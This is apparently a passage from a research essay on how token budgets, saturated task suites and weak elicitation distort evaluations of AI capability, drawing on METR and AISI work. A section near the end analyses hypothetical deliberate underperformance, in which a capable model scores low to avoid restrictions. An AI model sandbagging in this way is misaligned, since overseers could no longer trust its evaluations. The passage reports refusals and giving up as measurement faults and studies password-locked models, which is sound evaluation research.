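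AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but does not state which quantity it applies to. If tokens grew as human time raised to a power of at most 1, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's examples suggest hundreds of times as many. The examples fit better if human time grows as tokens raised to that power. The plot also excludes tasks that no model solved, many of which may need more tokens than the budget allowed. The tokens needed could therefore rise more steeply with human time than the fit shows.

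Other evidence suggests a weaker link between human time and token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings of coding tasks with the tokens that agents used, and found a rank correlation of 0.32. For 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour, agents used fewer tokens than for the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Those ratings cover a narrow range, and a relationship that is clear across tasks of one minute to ten hours can be weak within a narrower range. Human time seems to be a fair guide to which kinds of task a budget will cut off, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular task will be cut off.

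The link helps to explain why benchmark curves rise so smoothly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which need more anyway. A benchmark's curve mixes the two, because it is the average of the curves for its N tasks:

F(b) = (F₁(b) + F₂(b) + … + F_N(b)) / N.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens needed to succeed on a single task varies little on a logarithmic scale. Each task's success curve therefore climbs steeply around the amount that the task needs. If those amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average curve across tasks is close to a straight line, because each doubling of the budget lets the model solve another group of tasks. The average curve can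 therefore flatten simply because the benchmark has run out of longer tasks for the model to solve.

### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon at 80% reliability. To see how the budget affects this horizon, it calculated token-censored success rates. A run counts as a success at a given budget only if it reached the solution within that budget, so a run that succeeded after 8 million tokens is a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. For each budget, AISI fitted a logistic curve of success against human time, with a penalty that discourages extreme fits, and took the time at which the curve crossed 80% as the horizon.

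Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Unlike the Kaplan-Meier method, this method does not estimate what the stopped runs would have done later, so the 14-hour figure applies only to a budget of 50 million tokens.

The horizon grew sevenfold when the token budget grew twentyfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, and human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, the horizon should have grown 8 to 20 times. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that some failures on the longer tasks had other causes.

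The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks were 8 hours or longer. AISI wrote at the time that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. If the suite had not changed by July, 14 hours is longer than any task the models attempted, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

The 2-hour figure may be too low for a different reason. METR points out that an agent told it has a small budget may work differently from one whose long run is cut short. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens might try the quickest approach first, while one expecting 50 million might begin with a careful survey. A success rate taken from the early part of long runs is still a lower bound for the small budget, but it can overstate how much the additional tokens helped. METR adds that nobody knows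 how large this effect is in practice.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to turn their own abilities into reusable tools that need little compute, within a limit of 5 million tokens. The agents knew the limit, but 21 of 60 runs still hit it. When the researchers stated the limit but did not enforce it, some agents improved substantially. For most agents, the gap in performance had other causes.

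### Comparing models at one budget

A larger budget increased the time horizons of newer models by a larger factor than those of older models, so the measured rate of progress was faster. If the factor had been the same for every model, the doubling time would not have changed. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The technology news site The Decoder, in its 2026 report on AISI's findings, put the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Both are shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which used the smaller budget and went back to late 2024.

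AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its long-running series so that results remain comparable over time. The series is a reasonable record of what models can do within that budget, but it is a poor guide to what well-funded users can do, and it gets worse as models get better at using longer runs.

The distortion varies by field. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from its first successes to the point where its curve flattened. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.20 or less on the other three benchmarks. All but the capture-the-flag figure are based on only six models.

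A single budget can also censor more of one model's failures than another's, even when the models are from the same period. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test of two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Model E reached the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. Model F reached a 2.5-million-token limit on 19% of its failures and usually ended its attempts long before that. More of Model E's failures were therefore censored, and a larger budget was more likely to change them. But additional tokens brought diminishing returns for both models, and the researchers thought Model E might be wasting its tokens. Only longer runs could show whether its unfinished attempts were making progress.

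### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend a budget on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. Suppose a task counts as solved if any run solves it. With k independent runs of b/k tokens each, the chance of solving task i is

1 − (1 − Fᵢ(b/k))^k.

If the model had a constant chance of success in each million tokens, as the calculation in the previous section assumed, the chance of failure would be e^(−λb) whether or not the budget was split into several runs. Jorgensen and colleagues' result contradicts that assumption. If a task takes about 8 million tokens nearly every time, ten runs of 1 million will all fail where one run of 10 million would succeed. Splitting helps when short runs have a real chance of success and a long run can get stuck on a wrong idea.

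McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro only at 23 million tokens or more. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

These calculations assume that someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten. A hacker can do this by checking whether a break-in worked, but a patient has no easy way to tell which of ten pieces of medical advice is right.

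Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out when an agent should start afresh. They gave four agents 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, and recorded the best solution so far as the run went on. They compared solutions using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts provide a simple standard. If someone makes n attempts and then m more, each of the n + m is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best is among the first n are n to m. The difference in rating is therefore

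400 × log₁₀(n/m),

or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts.

Some agents beat this rate early in a run, but when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. The agents were still improving, but fresh attempts would have raised their scores more. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in a single long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than splitting them among ten short sessions.

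### Evidence for plateaus

HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens failing to help, as all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, which HealthBench doesn't allow. McFadyen and colleagues add that the cause could be missing medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or a limitation of the model that grades the answers.

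Ten short runs raised the share of HealthBench tasks solved from 50% to 78%, but noise in the grading may account for part of the increase, because the grading model's scores differed considerably from those of stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. This is true of an average, but when one passing score out of ten is enough to count a task as solved, a few scores that are too high by chance raise the result.

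*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports weak returns from additional tokens for agents that train other models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and the hardest benchmark in the study, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, a gain that could be due to chance. Additional tokens did help on two easier benchmarks. The study concludes that agents use the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and seldom find a better one.

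*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes the broadest case that scores plateau. It groups published results by the number of tokens used and averages the scores of the ten best models in each group. Additional tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every release period, and scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

Diminishing returns are consistent with AISI's results. If each doubling of tokens adds 5 points, a model at 1 million tokens needs another 1 million to gain 5 points, and a model at 50 million needs another 50 million. A plateau, where further doublings add nothing, would conflict with those results. But Ruiloba Portilla's groups contain different models, so scores could level off because the models that use the most tokens are no better than the rest, even if each model would improve with more tokens.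 Most of the benchmarks were also sets of questions rather than long practical tasks, and the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time.

AISI's evidence against plateaus also has a weakness. McFadyen and colleagues classed a curve as still rising if, over the last doubling of tokens, it was gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase, which requires a rise of only 0.3 points over that doubling. On the capture-the-flag tasks, with 355 runs per model, two successes during the last doubling would be enough. All ten models passed this test at 50 million tokens, but some may have been gaining very little.

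Flat curves can also result from the way a run ends. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a grading model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. Among SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback, 31% ended this way and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. It is unsurprising that a larger budget helped little there, since almost no run used up its budget. Those models had mostly stopped producing new answers, and the experiment cannot show whether a scaffold that pushed them towards a different approach would have helped.

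Changing the method has sometimes raised scores past a plateau. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested a model on competitive programming problems by having it repeatedly check and revise its answer. Scores levelled off, but running up to 16 of these revision processes in parallel raised them further. Liu and colleagues' agents stopped improving within a day on programming contest problems, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. This suggests that higher scores were possible on those problems than the agents reached.

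In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why plateaus were common in early reasoning models and are less common now. A model trained on tasks that used at most 100,000 tokens each may not improve when users give it more, and Tillman thinks this was true of OpenAI's o1. In the past year, developers have begun to produce models that keep improving at token budgets well beyond those used in training, though perhaps only in some fields. If Tillman is right, a plateau in an older model is weak evidence that its successor will level off at the same budget. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because developers do not publish how much compute each training task used.

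Short runs can replace some of the long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model could distinguish successive generations of AI models using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. A full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, can use up to 27 billion. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, so evaluators will still need long runs to find out.

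## Test suites that run out of hard tasks

A larger token budget cannot raise the score of a model that already solves every task. The measurement is then censored, because the evaluator knows only that the model's ability lies somewhere above the hardest task. Researchers call a test saturated when its tasks have become too easy to tell strong models apart. During 2026, for example, the leading models reached the end of the task suite METR used to measure time horizons, and in November METR published results from harder tasks.

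### From successes to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a scale that could cover models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

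For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the formula for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

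Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR's time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. The resulting curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, so the suite had no tasks long enough that the model would fail nearly every time.

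### Why the upper limit grows faster than the lower one

An invented suite of twelve tasks, three each at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, shows what happens as failures become rare. Three models each attempt every task once. Fixing β at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and gives p = h/(h + t). The limits in the table are the values of h at which the likelihood falls to about 15% of its maximum, a standard cut-off for a 95% interval.

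| Tasks solved | Best-fitting h | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 2.8 hours | 0.8 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 11 of 12 | 40 hours | 7 hours | 740 hours |
| 12 of 12 | None | 21 hours | None |

A failed task of length t contributes a factor of t/(h + t) to the likelihood. Once h is much larger than t, doubling h roughly halves that factor. The factors for solved tasks barely change, since they are already close to 1. For the model with one failure, h can therefore double four times above its best value before the fit becomes unacceptable. For the model with six failures, each doubling at high values of h divides the likelihood by nearly 64. With no failures, the likelihood keeps rising as h grows, so there is no best value.

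A strong model's many successes conflict with low values of h. If h were 4 hours, the chance of solving at least eleven of the twelve tasks would be under 1%. The lower limit on h therefore stays near the range the tasks cover, while the upper limit depends on a few failures.

But the lower limit of 21 hours in the last row is well beyond the longest task, which took 8 hours. Nobody has shown the model doing 21 hours of work. The limit depends on the assumed curve and would change with a different β.

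METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, with replacement, and refitting the curve each time. Each of the roughly 80 families is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If all of a model's failures on long tasks came from three families, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of those failures. These resamples would determine the upper end of a 95% interval, since only 2.5% of resamples lie above it.

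### Three models near the end of the suite

METR's estimates for three Anthropic models show this happening with real data.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 3.4 |

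The Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's original suite. The tasks that largely determined the results mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR addressed this by increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limits for recent models.

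The improvement lasted only until the following month, when Opus 4.6 came out and its upper limit was more than twice the length of any task in the enlarged suite. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite was nearly saturated and that telling capability levels apart had become very hard in this range. Cotra added that there are few of the longest tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than measured.

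The lower limits in the table rise from each model to the next. The upper limits do not follow the order of the estimates, because Mythos Preview has a higher estimated horizon than another model in the table but a lower upper limit.

Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If those five were a random sample of such tasks and a model solved them all, those results alone would give 95% confidence that the model's success rate on similar tasks was at least 55%, which is barely enough to establish a 50% horizon of 16 hours. With one failure, that lower bound would drop to 34%. METR's fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, so it can give a narrower range, but only by assuming that the pattern at shorter lengths continues at longer ones.

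When METR added Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Capability scores are usually published without any indication of which values are censored, but this notice provides one. The figure for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a best estimate cut off at the point where METR stopped trusting its scale. The 95% interval reaches down to 8.5 hours, which is the better lower bound for a reader who wants to allow for sampling error.

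Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. Repeated attempts at such tasks mostly give the same result, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of tasks than to the number of runs. METR needed new long tasks, but its tasks typically had about four human attempts each, so adding a 30-hour task could take well over 100 hours of skilled work.

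### How the choice of curve moves the estimate

The logistic curve distorts estimates at the top of the scale because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which strong models occasionally fail. A few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that fitting produces a shallower one. The shallower curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and, for a strong model, crosses 50% at a longer one.

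Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

This matters when evaluators use time horizons as lower bounds. A plain success rate can only rise when a model passes more attempts, so better elicitation never lowers it, but the fitted 50% horizon can fall when a model improves. For example, a better scaffold could remove a model's careless errors on short tasks and thereby shorten its reported horizon, even though the model had become more capable at every task length.

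METR had already corrected one error of this kind. Until March 2026, its procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

Barry then fitted other reasonable curves to the same results. Some gave all models a common slope or capped success at 99.5% to allow for careless errors. Others had thicker tails or assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and estimates of the 80% horizon differed by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave recent models a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve did, by up to 35%.

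Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The common-slope version did best, but several others came close, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Estimates for most models changed less than the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was nearest the end of the suite. Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, and estimates from the reasonable alternatives generally stayed within METR's published intervals.

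Trends over time are less sensitive to measurement error than individual time horizons, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's task lengths and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors near the upper end of a suite can change the trend's slope more, because they affect only the newest models.

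### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

All of METR's curves assume that equal multiples of human time add equal amounts of difficulty for an AI model. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, f, that converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, and all the models share it:

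log(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t).

Here αⱼ is the ability of model j. A second, more elaborate version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f. It also allows for similarity between tasks in the same family and for repeated runs that tend to agree. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent.

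Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Both new versions predicted unseen results better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

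For the strongest models, the new curves and the common-slope curve nearly coincide. This is mildly reassuring about task lengths where the suite has many tasks. It doesn't contradict Barry's finding that the horizon of Opus 4.6 depends on the curve, because Nguyen and Fithian compared only versions with a common slope, while Barry's range included curves whose slopes differ between models. The agreement also isn't evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours, where none of the versions has data.

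Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the near-linear relationship to continue past that point. If difficulty rose steeply after 30 hours, a model could do most 30-hour tasks and almost no 60-hour ones. If difficulty leveled off again, a model that managed 30-hour tasks might manage 100-hour ones with little improvement. The upper limits of METR's intervals, 55 and 66 hours, fall where the relationship is unknown, so they are extrapolations of the fitted line and don't show how models would perform on tasks that long.

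The reanalysis also offers a way to rank models without converting ability into hours. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, αⱼ, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly when rescaled, and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Ability scores don't solve the saturation problem, however, because a model that never fails has no highest plausible value for either α or h.

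### METR's harder tasks

METR published its update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

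The 27-hour figure is consistent with all the earlier lower limits but does not confirm them, since a strong result for a new model is little evidence about an old one. It casts some doubt on the earlier best estimates. An increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure. Starting from the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval, 5.3 hours, gives 3.8 months, close to METR's figure.

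One explanation is that 12 hours was too high, as most of Barry's alternative curves suggest. Another is that the new tasks are harder for AI models than old tasks of the same length, so any model would get a shorter horizon on them. The best public models in November may also have been somewhat below the trend. Comparing a single model's horizon on both sets of tasks would separate these explanations. Without that comparison, headline figures from the old and new suites don't belong in one series, because Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon for a particular population of tasks, and changing the population changes what the number measures.

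Cotra's forecasts show how an estimate near the end of a suite can mislead. In January 2026, before adding the new results to the trend, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that these forecasts already felt much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it comes from different tasks.

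### Abilities without a checkable answer

Longer tasks extend the scale only for work that a program can score. METR also tested models on judgement that matters for automating AI research. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

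A test that every model fails distinguishes between them no better than one that every model passes. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and hidden any progress. METR's graded judgements did show some progress. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. These grades depend on who gives them and have no natural unit like hours, so they do not yield a doubling time the way the software tasks do.

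OpenAI reported a similar gap that week. Its models did worse on real tasks that employees gave them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about the cause. Training may be part of it, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in coding and mathematics. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

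## How far weak elicitation and limited access hold scores down

A bigger token budget or a harder set of tasks is no help if the model refuses to start, cannot work its tools or has a poor prompt. These causes of shortfall have no natural unit like tokens or hours, so an evaluator cannot plot the score against them and see whether it is still rising. What an evaluator can do is test the same model in two ways. Suppose method e₀ yields S(M, e₀), and a better method e₁, from the same class and within the same budget, yields S(M, e₁). The ceiling is at least as high as the better result, so the shortfall of the first test satisfies

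u₀ ≥ S(M, e₁) − S(M, e₀).

In Project Naptime's retest, GPT-4 Turbo reached the maximum of 100%, so the original score was exactly 95 points too low. Most retests end below 100%, so the difference between the two scores is only the minimum shortfall.

A refusal causes a shortfall if the class of methods, E, includes removing the safeguards, but not if E covers only ordinary use of the product.

### Refusals and tool faults in AISI's transcripts

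AISI looked for losses of this kind in the logs of its own hacking tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers, A and B, each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The developers released these models between February 2024 and May 2025, so the fault rates are out of date, but the checks would work on any model. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then used programs to count and search messages, and had another language model label the messages in a subset.

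The worst case was a model labelled B4. Roughly 30% of its transcripts had about 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered the refusal into the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate did not distinguish these refusals from ordinary failures.

How much refusals lower a score depends on whether they are scattered at random or concentrated on particular tasks. Suppose a model solves each task 20% of the time when it tries. With ten attempts per task and no refusals, it would solve about 89% of tasks at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, the figure falls to 78%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, the figure falls to 62%, and more attempts would not help with the refused tasks.

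An evaluator who has counted the refusals can treat them as missing outcomes and apply Manski's range. If a model solves 20% of attempts, fails 50% and refuses 30%, its success rate without refusals would be between 20% and 50%, with all else unchanged. Few other causes of shortfall are as easy to identify in the runs they affect.

Three models, B1, B2 and B3, gave up less openly. They would make an initial attempt, then declare the task impossible, ask for help or tell the user what to do next. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20–60% of their messages contained such statements. They called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Each time a model failed to call one, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which used up part of the 2.5-million-token budget and cluttered the model's context. AISI thought different prompts might help.

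A broken tool or a bug in the test software can make a task impossible for any model. AISI checked that every model could call every tool, and found very few calls that the software had failed to read. It also looked for suspiciously short successes, which might mean a model had guessed the answer or the grading was faulty, and found none.

Another check concerned reasoning, the working-out that some models produce before they answer. AISI had set all the reasoning models to high effort and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but A3 and A4 used hardly any. Reporting only the settings would have misled readers about the test.

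No single check caught everything. The language model that labelled messages found almost no refusals by B5 in the tasks it examined, but a keyword search of the transcripts found a refusal phrase in 10% of B5's attempts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The language model's labels measured the share of messages in a small sample, while the keyword search flagged any transcript that contained a phrase even once.

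Finding the faults is fairly cheap. Labelling ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 for each statement AISI searched for. At that rate, labelling all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, and probably less, because successful attempts were shorter. AISI did not fix the faults and repeat the tests, so it could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved without them, but it thought B4's pass rate might have been much higher.

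### Prompts, scaffolds and time

A poor prompt can fail to make clear what counts as success, and a poor scaffold can leave out information the model needs. In AISI's tests, the scaffold returned the model's earlier messages at each step but not its earlier reasoning, so a model that had worked out a plan without writing it in a message would have had to work it out again. Evaluators can detect problems like this by reading failed attempts, changing one thing and running the same tasks again.

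AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) sets out steps for researchers to follow. They choose a baseline for comparison, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for and fix "egregious failures", check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record the changes that made no difference, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

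The protocol also covers leaks between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. If someone tries twenty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score will reflect some luck as well as any real improvement. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and testing it on another avoids this.

AISI cites research that found elicitation techniques could improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This estimate cannot be converted into points on a particular test. It also describes gains over a basic set-up, so an evaluator who already uses most of the techniques will have less to gain.

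This work takes time, and evaluators who test a model before release may have little of it. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before publishing its evaluation in September. It ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. If Anthropic's own elicitation fell short, conclusions based on its scores could understate what the model can do.

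In June, METR (2026) ran a quicker evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. With more time, an evaluator could reword those instructions and see whether the failures disappeared. An evaluator could also record the best score at the end of each working day. If the score was still rising on the last day, the testing window probably held it down.

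Evaluators can use their time better when they can see the model's reasoning. From a wrong answer alone, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the skill, misunderstood the question or believed that a tool was broken. Hiding the reasoning can lower a score only indirectly, by making the faults that hold it down harder to find and fix. Anthropic let METR see the reasoning of Mythos 5.1.

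### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

For most models, nobody knows the best possible performance, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall an elicitation technique has removed. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers could measure performance with the password, then try to recover that performance without it.

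The share of the hidden performance that a technique recovers is

R = (S_after − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked).

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 70% with the password and 10% without it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 64%, it has recovered 54 of the 60 hidden points, or 90%.

Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks. A few examples from one area could hardly teach a model to do well in others, so it must already have had most of the ability rather than learned it from fine-tuning.

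When people could not supply demonstrations but could still judge answers, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good ones. This often worked too, though less reliably.

The researchers warned that their models differ from models whose abilities are hidden by accident. A password sharply divides two kinds of behaviour, and real models may have no such division. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reveal an ability that would be very hard to reach by prompting, which is some reason to base an upper limit on fine-tuning. It does not show how often ordinary models have such abilities.

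Outside evaluators usually cannot fine-tune a closed model unless its developer allows it. They can get a rough idea of how much fine-tuning might raise its scores by fine-tuning an open-weight model and comparing that model's scores on the same tasks before and after. The gain may differ for the closed model, particularly if its developer has already trained it heavily on similar tasks.

### Why deliberate underperformance is different

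A model could also deliberately score lower than it can. An evaluator can count refusals and tool faults but may be unable to tell a deliberate wrong answer from an honest mistake. Deliberate errors would also distort the data differently than refusals and tool faults do.

Suppose a poor scaffold lowers every model's score by about 10 points. Two models that could score at most 55% and 95% would then score 45% and 85%. Both scores are too low, but their order is right, and an evaluator who learned the size of the loss could correct for it.

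Suppose instead that models hold back only when their full ability would lead to restrictions. The model with a ceiling of 55% has no reason to hold back and scores 55%. The model with a ceiling of 95% does hold back and scores 40%. The shortfalls are 0 and 55 points, and the more capable model appears weaker.

This is an extreme case of informative censoring because the limit on a model's score is unknown, and both the limit and the chance that there is one vary with the model's ceiling. If every model stopped at the same known score, an evaluator could treat those scores like runs that ended at a common token budget.

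Corrections based on weaker models would fail for the same reason. In the example, an evaluator who studied only the 55% model would find no shortfall and have no reason to adjust the 40% score. Results from models with no hidden capability are weak evidence about a model that has some, and the error is greatest for the most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm.

Barnett and Thiergart doubted that fine-tuning could correct for a model's underperformance on tasks where people cannot demonstrate good performance. The password experiment suggests that reinforcement learning might still help if people can judge the results. The model's reasoning text may give them further evidence, but finding nothing suspicious in it would not prove that the model had done its best.

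### What academic papers disclose

*Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how often academic papers disclose their testing methods. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers, published from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested a named language model on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to extract the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

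| Information | Share of full texts that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model used its reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.18% |

The percentages for reasoning and tools cover only papers whose model offered those features. Of the abstracts of papers on reasoning models, 2.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers disclosed them all.

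A missing detail leaves readers unsure which users the lower bound covers, even if the researchers elicited the model well. Still, about 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model the researchers had tested.

The audit mainly measured how far the models tested in papers were behind the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. This is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is a reason not to treat a low score in a recent paper as evidence about current models, but it isn't a shortfall in the sense used here, because a weak model may have scored as high as it could.

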